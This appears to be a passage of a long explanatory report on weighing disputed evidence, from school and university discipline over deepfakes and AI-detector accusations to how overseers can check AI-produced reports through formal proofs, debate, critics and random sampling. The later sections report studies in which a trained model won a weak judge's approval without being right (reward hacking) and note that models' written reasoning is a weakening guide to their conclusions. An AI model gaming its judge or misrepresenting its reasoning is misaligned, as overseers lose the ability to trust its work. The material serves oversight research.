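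If the evidence is still evenly balanced, the company has not proved the threat and should not dismiss the driver for it. It also has not proved that the colleague faked the recording. Accusing the colleague of fabrication would be a new disciplinary charge, which needs its own notice, evidence and chance to respond.

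## School and university discipline

Before a public school in the United States suspends a pupil, even briefly, it must tell the pupil what the accusation is and, if the pupil denies it, explain its evidence and listen to the pupil's side. The Supreme Court established this requirement in *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), by five votes to four.

The case came from Columbus, Ohio, where one pupil said he had only been a bystander when a disturbance damaged a school lunchroom. His school suspended him and at least 75 others the same day and never gave him a hearing. Under the opinion, published by Justia, the hearing can be a conversation minutes after the incident, and for a short suspension the school need not let the pupil bring a lawyer or call or question witnesses. If a pupil is dangerous or disruptive, the school can send them home at once and hold the hearing as soon as practicable.

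Suppose a school has a clip of a pupil shouting abuse. To explain its evidence properly, the school should play the whole clip and say who supplied it. The pupil might recognise a sentence from a video they once posted, or say they were absent that day. But *Goss* does not require the school to check the pupil's answer, so a principal could listen, believe a fake and lawfully suspend an innocent pupil. Justice Powell argued in dissent that an absence of less than 5% of the school year was too minor for the Constitution to protect against. His argument is harder to accept when the whole school has seen the clip, because other pupils may take the suspension as proof that the clip is real, as could have happened to the principal at Pikesville.

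The Court said that longer suspensions and expulsions may require more formal procedures. In the Gillis Long Desk Manual, a Louisiana legal guide, *8.2 Constitutional Requirements* explains that a pupil facing expulsion is entitled to a hearing before an impartial decision-maker. Lower federal courts have applied the same constitutional protection to expulsions from public universities since 1961. Private universities have more freedom, but a court may still make them follow their own rules.

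University panels often use the same standard of proof as civil courts. Adelphi University in New York requires a preponderance of the relevant information. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), which reviews students' complaints in England and Wales, expects the university to prove misconduct on the balance of probability, an equivalent standard.

### The images in Lafourche Parish

Early on August 26, 2025, girls at a middle school in Lafourche Parish, Louisiana, told a guidance counsellor that AI-made nude images of pupils were circulating. They had heard about the images from boys at the school but had not seen them. Hollingsworth and Brook (2025) report in *13-year-old girl attacked a boy* that the boys shared the images on Snapchat, an app that deletes messages seconds after someone views them. No pupil admitted responsibility, and a sheriff's deputy searched social media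 but did not find the images. When the principal checked again at 2 p.m., she knew of no pictures.

About 15 minutes later, one of the girls boarded the school bus and saw a boy showing the images to a friend. A photograph taken on the bus supports her account. She slapped him twice, two classmates joined in, and she then punched and stomped on him.

A pupil's video of the fight spread on Facebook, where many people demanded punishment. Officers investigating the fight obtained search warrants for phones and social media accounts. They found AI-generated nude images of eight girls at the school and two adults, according to *Lafourche Parish Officials Provide Additional Information Related to Sixth Ward Middle School* (Lafourche Parish Sheriff's Office, 2025).

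The failed search on the first day was weak evidence that the images did not exist, because Snapchat deletes messages and a search of public posts would probably have found nothing even if they did. If the search had a one in ten chance of finding real images, its failure should have lowered a 50% belief in the girls' story only to about 47%. The principal seems to have given it much more weight. She was asked at the disciplinary hearing why the deputy had not checked the boy's phone, and answered that "kids lie a lot".

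In the principal's defence, the girls were repeating what others had told them, so they were not independent witnesses. The sheriff and the superintendent said that staff had interviewed pupils and contacted parents, and had no sign that violence was likely. The superintendent also called the public account of the case one-sided. But the school could have put the girl and the boy she accused on different buses without being sure the images existed. It could also have let her call her father, which she says staff refused to do. Neither step would have punished the boy, and both would have been easy to reverse if the rumour had turned out to be false.

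The girl had her disciplinary hearing three weeks later, on the same day the sheriff's department charged the first boy with ten counts of unlawfully sharing AI-generated images. The panel expelled her anyway. The principal would not tell her lawyers whether the school had disciplined the boy, and the district said federal privacy law prevented it from discussing individual pupils.

The bus video was genuine and showed an assault, but it did not show the hours of teasing or the girls' attempts to get help. Authenticating it would not have shown the panel how severe the penalty should be. The superintendent later told the school board that people can be "both victims and perpetrators". That is a fair point and a reason to investigate both sets of misconduct with equal care before deciding on a penalty.

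On November 5 the board let the girl return to her school on probation. Hollingsworth and Brook report that she had missed more than ten weeks there and had received treatment for depression and anxiety. Accounts differ on what happened to the expulsion; KPEL, a local radio station, says it remained on her record. The sheriff's department charged a second boy in December and did not charge the girl. Her family told CBS News that it planned to sue the district in federal court.

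### Tips, rumours and school rules

Staff at a private school in Pennsylvania may also have received a warning without images to support it. In a lawsuit, 13 girls and 18 of their parents allege that Lancaster Country Day School received an anonymous tip in November 2023 that a pupil was making nude images of classmates, and did not report it or investigate properly. According to the complaint, two boys made about 350 images of at least 59 girls, continued until at least May 2024, and both pleaded guilty in March 2026 (summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Lancaster Country Day School Sued Over AI Deepfake Images of Students* (2026)). The school has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it met its legal duties (WHP 580's *School Seeks Dismissal of AI Deepfake Lawsuit* (2026)).

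No court has ruled on these allegations. If they are true, the school had six months to find better evidence than an anonymous tip. A pupil could send such a tip to get a rival into trouble, so it is not enough to discipline anyone, but the school can still act on it by reporting the matter and asking the police to preserve messages before they disappear. Teachers should not collect or forward the images themselves, because copying sexual images of children is usually illegal, even when AI made them.

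A school can sometimes act without knowing whether a picture is real. Sharing a nude photograph of a girl harms her whether it is real or fake, so the school mainly needs to find out who shared it. Two young women in Utah are suing their former school district over real and fake nude photographs that they say boys at their high school shared. The lawsuit alleges that the principal told one girl and her parents not to "ruin these boys' lives", according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *In a Utah high school, boys shared nude and fake photos* (2026). Authenticity matters much more when a recording is the evidence of misconduct, as with the clip of a pupil shouting abuse.

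Teachers can be targets too. In June 2026 a school in Guwahati, India, opened an inquiry after social media posts alleged that a pupil had made explicit deepfakes of pupils and teachers. Lahkar reports in *Guwahati's SFS School Launches Inquiry Into Alleged AI Deepfake Images* that the school suspended those directly involved while it investigated. An American public school could do the same if it thought the pupils were likely to cause more harm, but it would have to hear from them promptly. A social media post accusing a pupil of making a deepfake can also be false.

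Estimates of how common these incidents are depend on what researchers count. CBS News, citing Thorn, a charity that works against child sexual abuse, reports that about one in 17 young people has been the target of a deepfake nude. The share who have made one may differ, because a single pupil can target dozens of classmates. Some victims never learn that an image exists, and others may have heard only a false rumour about one.

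Many schools are poorly prepared for deepfakes. Many educators know little about the risk, according to survey data reported in *Fake AI Images Are Targeting Students and Teachers. Schools Aren't Prepared* (Banerji, 2026). When the Lafourche images appeared, the district was only starting to write AI policies, its guidance for schools dealt mainly with academic work, and its lessons on cyberbullying dated from 2018.

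Louisiana has since banned pupils and staff from using deepfakes to harass, coerce or intimidate a pupil, effective August 1, 2026. The Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 346* (2026) covers sound as well as pictures, and applies to any digital manipulation that would fool a reasonable observer, so a school need not prove that anyone used AI. However, it does not protect teachers or set out a procedure for investigating complaints. It leaves the details to the state education board, which could make rules for cases where a pupil reports an image that nobody can find.

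### When a detector flags an essay

Universities more often have to decide whether a student used AI to write an essay. Nobody disputes who submitted it, but there may be no original to compare it with and no one who saw the student write it. Many investigations therefore start with an AI detector.

Turnitin, whose plagiarism software many universities already use, also sells an AI detector. According to the University of Melbourne's *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool*, the detector looks for highly predictable patterns of language. Chatbots often write predictable prose because they tend to choose likely words, but a careful student with a limited English vocabulary who relies on common phrases often does too.

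In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford University ran seven AI-text detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged about 61% of the essays as AI-generated. The experiment did not include Turnitin's detector, and developers have released many new versions since, so it does not show how often current detectors make this mistake. It is still a good reason to ask for a detector's current error rate on second-language writers.

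The University of Melbourne defends its use of Turnitin by arguing that much of the criticism concerns poor-quality free tools. It adds that a high score does not automatically lead to an accusation. This is a sensible way to use a detector, as long as the person reading the score actually looks for other evidence.

Turnitin's percentage estimates how much of the text AI wrote, so a score of 100% does not mean that the student certainly cheated. As with recordings, the chance that a flag is correct depends on how many of the essays are AI-written. AI writing is probably much more common in student essays than deepfakes are among recordings in federal court, so a flag from an equally accurate detector would be more likely to be correct. But it still would not show whether the student had a chatbot write the argument or used permitted software to tidy the grammar.

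### The Adelphi ruling

A dispute at Adelphi University shows how a school can find a student guilty of misconduct based on an AI detector's score, with little further inquiry. In November 2024 Orion Newby, a first-year student, submitted an essay for a history course after getting help from a tutor in one of the university's support programmes. The professor gave it zero and reported him for using AI, citing a Turnitin score of 100%.

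Newby denied that AI had written it. The professor reported that Newby admitted using Grammarly, a writing assistant that corrects grammar but can also generate text. Newby stated in his court petition that he had denied using it to write the essay. He also sent the university results from two other detectors, both showing a 0% chance of AI authorship. The university's academic integrity officer found him responsible and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop.

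The next day the professor emailed Newby to say he had expected the officer's team to make its own decision, but the system seemed to treat a student as responsible "unless you contest the claim again". Newby appealed, and two days later the same officer rejected the appeal, saying that a group of faculty had found the professor's evidence sufficient.

In January 2026 the Supreme Court in Nassau County, a New York trial court, annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to remove it from Newby's record. In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026), Justice Marber held that the professor's email at least undermined the accusation. She also found that Adelphi had not let Newby consult an adviser of his choice, had ignored his detector results and had given the appeal to the officer who made the original decision.

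The procedural grounds are more convincing. The professor said in his email that he had expected somebody else to look into it, but he did not say that he now believed Newby had written the essay. The two clean results were weak evidence of authorship, since any student can try several detectors and submit the favourable scores. But if Adelphi was willing to rely on one detector, it needed a reason to ignore two others that disagreed. Given the conflict, someone should have asked Newby and his tutor how he had written the essay.

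The judge did not decide who wrote the essay. New York courts give private universities broad discretion over discipline and ask only whether the university acted arbitrarily or broke its own rules. A university that followed its procedures and gave reasons could therefore make the same finding about the same essay, and a court might uphold it.

### Drafts, references and oral examinations

The OIA's *Casework note* tells universities to consider a range of evidence, understand the limits of detectors and ask students for notes and drafts. Students should receive all the relevant evidence, including the detector's report, in time to respond. Universities should also consider whether a suspicion reflects bias against the writing style of disabled students or those whose first language is not English.

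In several of the complaints in the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* series, a panel failed to consider drafts and notes properly. In one, an autistic student explained how they had planned and prepared an essay. The panel compared the essay with the student's other work, but did not address the planning evidence or share everything it had used for the comparison. The OIA upheld the complaint, and the university reconsidered the case and found no misconduct. The detector had previously flagged another of the student's essays, which the university had accepted as the student's own, so a second flag on the same person's writing may just repeat the first mistake.

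Invented references are stronger evidence than a detector score, because chatbots are known for producing them. In another case, a postgraduate's essay contained references that did not exist. The student blamed poor record-keeping and supplied the correct sources along with earlier versions of the essay. The university still found misconduct. It agreed to reconsider the case after the OIA questioned its reasoning.

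A panel could test a student's claim to have muddled their references by comparing each false reference with the source the student says they meant. If the author and title are right but the year is wrong, the claim is plausible. If the article, journal and author have nothing to do with the supposed source, it is more likely that a chatbot made up the reference. Even then, the student may have used the chatbot only for the bibliography, which may deserve a smaller penalty than having it write the whole essay.

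A word processor's version history can provide similar evidence by showing how a document grew. If an essay developed over a week, with abandoned paragraphs and notes that match the final argument, a chatbot is unlikely to have written it in one go. But a student can copy out a chatbot's answer slowly, or ask it for a rough draft and several revisions. A large block of text that appears all at once doesn't prove that a chatbot wrote it either, since the student may have written it in another program. The OIA advises universities that rely on a file's metadata to explain what they think it shows and let the student respond.

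Universities also use an oral examination, or viva, to test whether a student understands the work. Students who wrote an essay should be able to discuss it, but a student who is nervous or is questioned long after submission may do badly, and a student who carefully studied a chatbot's essay may do well. In one case the OIA upheld an international student's complaint after a university relied on a viva alone. The student said the delay since submission had affected their memory. The university had not shared its evidence beforehand, and the examiners had asked about the subject but not about how the student had done the work.

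Panels can also misunderstand what a student tells them. In another case, a panel recorded that an international student had admitted using AI to translate and paraphrase, but the transcript showed that the student had described using Google to find synonyms. The OIA also criticised the university for not asking to see drafts, as its own procedures required, and for not considering whether Turnitin might be less reliable for non-native speakers. Aformeziem (2026) writes in *Catching the wrong students* that substantial research supports that concern. The OIA upheld only part of the complaint, because another person had helped the student more than the university's rules allowed.

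A viva is much more useful when the student makes a clear admission. One student told examiners that AI had helped write their dissertation, which they had not declared on the submission form. The university also considered the student's draft notes and written response, and it had already pointed the student to its clear policy on AI. The student felt they deserved credit for being honest, but the OIA rejected their complaint.

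Students sometimes use detectors against universities. An MBA student complained that a detector had found AI-generated passages in the feedback on their dissertation. The university replied that detectors were not conclusive, and the OIA agreed that the university could reasonably give more weight to the marker's explanation of how they had marked the work. A student accused because of a detector score could fairly ask the university to give their account the same attention.

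These complaints are a small and unusual sample. The OIA says universities are seeing more AI misconduct but few cases reach it, perhaps because students who receive a warning or extra teaching have little reason to complain. Its decisions are therefore more useful as examples of what can go wrong than as a measure of how often universities accuse innocent students.

Universities could avoid some of these disputes by telling students at the start of a course to keep their notes and drafts. Without that instruction, a missing draft is weak evidence of misconduct, because many honest students overwrite the same file and throw away their notes. If everyone knows the rule, a student who has kept nothing has more to explain, although a lost laptop or a failed backup would still be a reasonable explanation.

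## What overseers of AI systems can take from this practice

A university panel that doubts an essay can ask the student for notes and drafts. An overseer, the person responsible for judging an AI system's work, may have much less evidence to work with. Suppose a city official asks an AI system which bridges to repair first. The system reads ten years of inspection records and produces a report with 200 factual claims. Nobody disputes where the report came from, but the official is not an engineer, has no time to read all the records, and has to decide whether to close a bridge.

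Courts, employers and schools have ways to judge evidence they cannot assess just by looking at it. Several also work for AI output, and researchers have tested some of them.

### Putting the burden on the producer

Under the draft federal rule on deepfakes, the party offering evidence has more to prove only after the other side challenges it with supporting evidence. An overseer can reasonably demand support for every claim an AI system makes from the start, because the system can attach a page reference to each of 200 claims in minutes.

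Mathematicians have taken this furthest. In a formal proof, as Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, every step has been checked against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A computer normally does the checking because there are so many steps. Lean, a widely used program for this, rejects a proof if any step does not follow from earlier ones, so a reader can trust the result without following the argument.

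In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, written by dozens of AI agents. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Lance Martin and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes how a team of 1,000 agents later reproduced a formal proof of the theorem. Nobody has to trust the agents or read their messages, because the proof checker Lean checks every proof by the same rules, whoever wrote it.

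The reader still has to check that the formal statement is the intended one. *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* (Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor) warns that a Lean certificate shows that a conclusion follows from certain assumptions, but not that "the statement means what you think it means". This check is fairly easy for Fermat's theorem, which takes one line to state. It is harder for a railway that wants proof that its signals never let two trains onto the same section of track. If the formal definition treats a train as a single point, Lean could accept the proof even though the signals let a second train in while the back of a long one is still on the section. A proof can also be worthless because its assumptions contradict each other, since any conclusion then follows from them, even a false one. Someone who knows railways should read the definitions and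 try them on a few simple cases, including one in which two trains should collide.

A formal proof may also differ from the written argument published with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that this happened with OpenAI's proof that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can blow up. The theorem Lean checked still holds, but a reader who wants to build on the written argument cannot assume that Lean checked that too.

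In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Three of the papers without code have since been retracted over a sign error, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. The post recommends testing AI-written Lean code before relying on it, and notes that nobody has yet done this systematically for OpenAI's papers. Lean itself has had a bug that affected its reliability, so it makes sense to check important results with a second program as well.

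In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He is right, but Lean is a better authority than the person offering the evidence. Like a phone company supplying call records, it has no stake in the result, and anyone can run it again.

No program can prove from inspection records that a bridge is unsafe, but an official can ask for a link from each claim to the relevant record, and for every calculation in a form that someone can run again. Anyone can confirm that the cited record exists and gives the crack's width as four millimetres, though it takes an engineer to decide whether such a crack is dangerous.

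The official can also ask whether the evidence would justify the conclusion if every claim in it were true. In May 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's case about the risks of AI that automates AI research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of problems with the survey's sample size, questions and framing. It found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion, and it did not have to prove the conclusion false to say so.

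### Hearing from an opponent

Courts expect the opposing party to look for flaws in evidence. The closest equivalent in AI research is debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker AI system decides which is right. This method depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one system argues for one answer and the judge can often ask it questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that an overseer deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in much the same position as that judge. In earlier experiments with human judges, many mistakes under consultancy happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

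In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debate helped weaker judges answer questions about a text that only the debaters could read. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that this advantage shrinks when judges can read the text themselves. The debaters in the 2024 study may have helped mainly by quoting passages that the judges could not see. Experiments in which nothing is hidden are more relevant to the bridge official, who has the records but not the expertise.

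Elasky and colleagues ran such an experiment with programming problems and visual puzzles. One model proposed a solution, a second model, the critic, said whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They tried five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. In three, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. In the other two, it made no difference.

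The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked what it said. In the two unsuccessful pairings, judges checked less when they had a critic and relied on its word when it raised objections. Five pairings are too few for a general rule, but jurors may defer to an expert in the same way.

A single independent critique provided most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added no measurable improvement. The official could therefore ask a second AI system for one list of objections and look each one up. If one objection is that the report has confused two bridges with similar names, the official can settle it by opening two files.

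Debate may also help people, though the evidence is weaker than it appears. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological subject, read a short debate between two AI systems, and chose again. About half began with a false belief about the subject. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a separate group that heard from only one AI system, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

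The percentages imply 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the other. With groups that small, the debate group's final score of 57.6% is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing or the other group's 48.8%. The experiment shows that a debate can correct some mistaken beliefs, but it doesn't show that someone who has read a debate can be trusted to decide whether to close a bridge.

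Participants' confidence was some guide to their accuracy. Across the debate and group discussion experiments, those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all participants. Combining small groups' votes, weighted by confidence, gave 65% accuracy. Discussing the question after the debate did not improve accuracy, so members of a panel reviewing an AI report should probably each write down a verdict before anyone speaks.

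When Carro and colleagues replaced the people with AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but the accuracy of a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72% to 48%. More recent models may do better. Anyone who wants an AI to judge a debate should first test it on questions with known answers.

Adding more AI judges may not help much because they may make the same mistakes as the first, just as a second detector may. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports on 83 cases that one AI judge got confidently wrong. In 82 of them, the median verdict of three other AI judges was the same wrong answer.

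An opponent can also help during training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker AI judge approved its answers. As training went on, the judge approved more answers although fewer were correct. When a critic argued against each answer, the judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the model's best score was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic.

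In early runs the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A 150-word limit solved this but sometimes left the critic too little room to explain a real flaw. Courts face the same trade-off when they limit the length of legal briefs.

### When the answer key is wrong

Overseers often decide how far to trust an AI system by testing it on problems with known answers. This works only if the answers are right. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from experts in theoretical physics. A leading specialist could solve a typical one in about a day or less. The best AI agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3 per problem.

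Astra's score looked lower at first because the researchers had marked several more of its answers wrong. When they rechecked those answers with the experts who had written the problems, the experts found subtle mistakes in their own solutions. After the experts corrected them, Astra's answer was right in each of these cases. The researchers also found two questions that did not fully specify which conventions to use, so they changed the marking to allow for the agents' different choices.

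If an AI system is more accurate than the answer key, the key will be wrong in most of their disagreements. Suppose the system is right on 98 problems out of 100, the key is right on 95, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about seven problems, and the system will be right on about five of those. An overseer who treats every disagreement as an AI error will underestimate the system's accuracy and may change answers that were already right.

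Rechecking only the answers where the expert and the AI system disagree misses any mistakes they share. Some of the experts in this study had used AI tools to solve their own problems, which makes shared mistakes more likely. It would be safer to recheck a few matching answers too. When two answers differ, a third expert should see both without knowing which came from the AI system, similar to the blind verification that forensic guides recommend.

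A correct answer also doesn't show that the system used a sound method. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) gives the example of a problem meant to test mathematical analysis, which a model solves by bisection, repeatedly halving a range of numbers until it finds one that fits. Every step is correct, but the model has not done the analysis. The model might fail on a similar problem where trial and error does not work.

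AI checkers do not yet reliably spot such shortcuts. When three of them examined the same 300 solutions, two each flagged about 26% and the third flagged 46%. They also missed more shortcuts on problems they could not solve themselves, where an overseer most needs help.

The report may contradict the city's list of bridges, for example about the year a bridge was built. The list could be wrong, so the official should look for the original construction drawings before marking this as an error.

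### Access to the evidence

Outsiders need an AI company's internal records to assess its claims properly, just as a forensic examiner needs the original file. AI companies supply most of what the public knows about their technology and its risks, as Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

From August to October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing, and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure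 nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

The access also let METR compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In August the public version of a company risk report said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two and it called a figure above two plausible. Someone who read only the public version could not have known how close the estimate was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

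Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other AI developers move faster.

The redactions matter because the published evidence is much less conclusive. METR's main public measure, based on test scores, gave a speed-up of 1.9 times, but other ways of analysing the scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. At the low end, there would be hardly any acceleration to explain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) suggests that METR has a stronger case than the part it was allowed to publish. That may well be true, but readers have to trust METR on this.

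METR handled this about as well as it could. It had negotiated the right to say when its conclusions depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. It took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed that person's work.

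But METR depended on Anthropic's permission. Midway through, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. A judge could have ordered a party to produce the records needed for such a check. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. A court-appointed expert does not face that pressure in the same way.

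When a court seals trade secrets, the opponent's expert can still examine them. AI companies could similarly show the redacted evidence to a second evaluator, who would publish only whether they reached the same conclusion as the first. This would reveal no secrets to competitors, and the public would no longer have to rely on a single team's judgment.

### Checking a random sample

The bridge official cannot trace all 200 claims to their sources, but can choose some at random and check those fully. If 10% of the claims are false, the chance that ten randomly chosen claims are all true is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Checking ten claims has about a 65% chance of finding at least one false claim, and checking 30 raises that to 96%.

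The table shows the chance of finding at least one false claim in a long report.

| Share of claims that are false | 10 checked | 30 checked | 100 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | 99% |
| 10% | 65% | 96% | Almost 100% |

A sample is good at showing that a report is careless, but much worse at finding a rare mistake. If two of the 200 claims are false, 30 checks will probably miss both, and one of them may be the claim that a bridge is safe. The official should therefore check every claim the decision depends on and sample the rest.

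These figures also hold only if a check always catches a false claim. If the official catches only half of them, 30 checks have a 79% chance of finding an error when 10% of the claims are false. Checking 30 claims properly is usually better than skimming 60.

An overseer should do more of the checking on work that has no other protection. Three of OpenAI's 722 papers were later retracted, and all three were among the roughly 400 without Lean code. A random sample of 30 from all 722 would have had about a 12% chance of including at least one of the three. Drawing the 30 only from the papers without Lean code would have raised the chance to about 21%.

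After the report is finished, the official should use random numbers to choose which claims to check, and should not take suggestions from the system or its supplier. If a claim is false, the reason matters as much as the number of errors. A mistyped date may affect nothing else, but if the system has read inches as centimetres, every measurement from the same set of records needs checking.

### Where the comparison with a courtroom fails

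An AI system can't be sent to prison for a false statement, as a witness who lies under oath can. Its developer can train it to avoid mistakes, but the experiment by Kenton and colleagues shows that rewarding a system for a judge's approval can teach it to win approval without being right. The city should therefore make a named person responsible for the report, as Louisiana does with lawyers, and give that person enough time to check it, since a signature means very little without that check.

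Most AI debates also lack an opponent with first-hand knowledge. In *Troy*, the barbershop's co-owner could explain why her footage was in two clips, because she had saved it herself. The two debaters that Carro and colleagues used were copies of the same model, and neither had such knowledge of the subject. If an inspector noticed a crack but forgot to record it, a second AI system reading the same files will miss it too, so overseers could learn more by phoning the inspector than by running another round of debate.

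Overseers of AI systems can also have much more to check than courts do. Deepfake challenges are still rare in federal courts, but AI systems can produce work faster than anyone can check it. Proofs and Prompts reports that OpenAI's models worked for an average of about three hours on each of its 722 results. If one specialist needed a week to check each result, checking them all would take almost 14 years. The official can make checking easier by asking for less. A report with 20 claims that bear directly on which bridge to close would be more useful than one with 200, and one person could check all of it.

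An AI system often supplies both the claim and the explanation for it, and this is the hardest difference to deal with. A lawyer can compare a witness's account with what other people saw, but if the official asks the AI system why it ranked a bridge first, the answer may repeat the original mistake in more convincing words. Some systems write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning is becoming a weaker guide to how they reach their conclusions.

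The official needs tests that do not rely on the system's own account. The questions in the draft note to Rule 707, such as whether anyone has validated the system in similar conditions, are a good start. The official can also rerun the system on altered records. For example, if the report says a bridge ranks first because of a crack in the main beam, the official can remove the crack from a copy of the records. If the bridge still ranks first, the crack was probably not the main reason, and an engineer should find the main reason before anyone closes the road.
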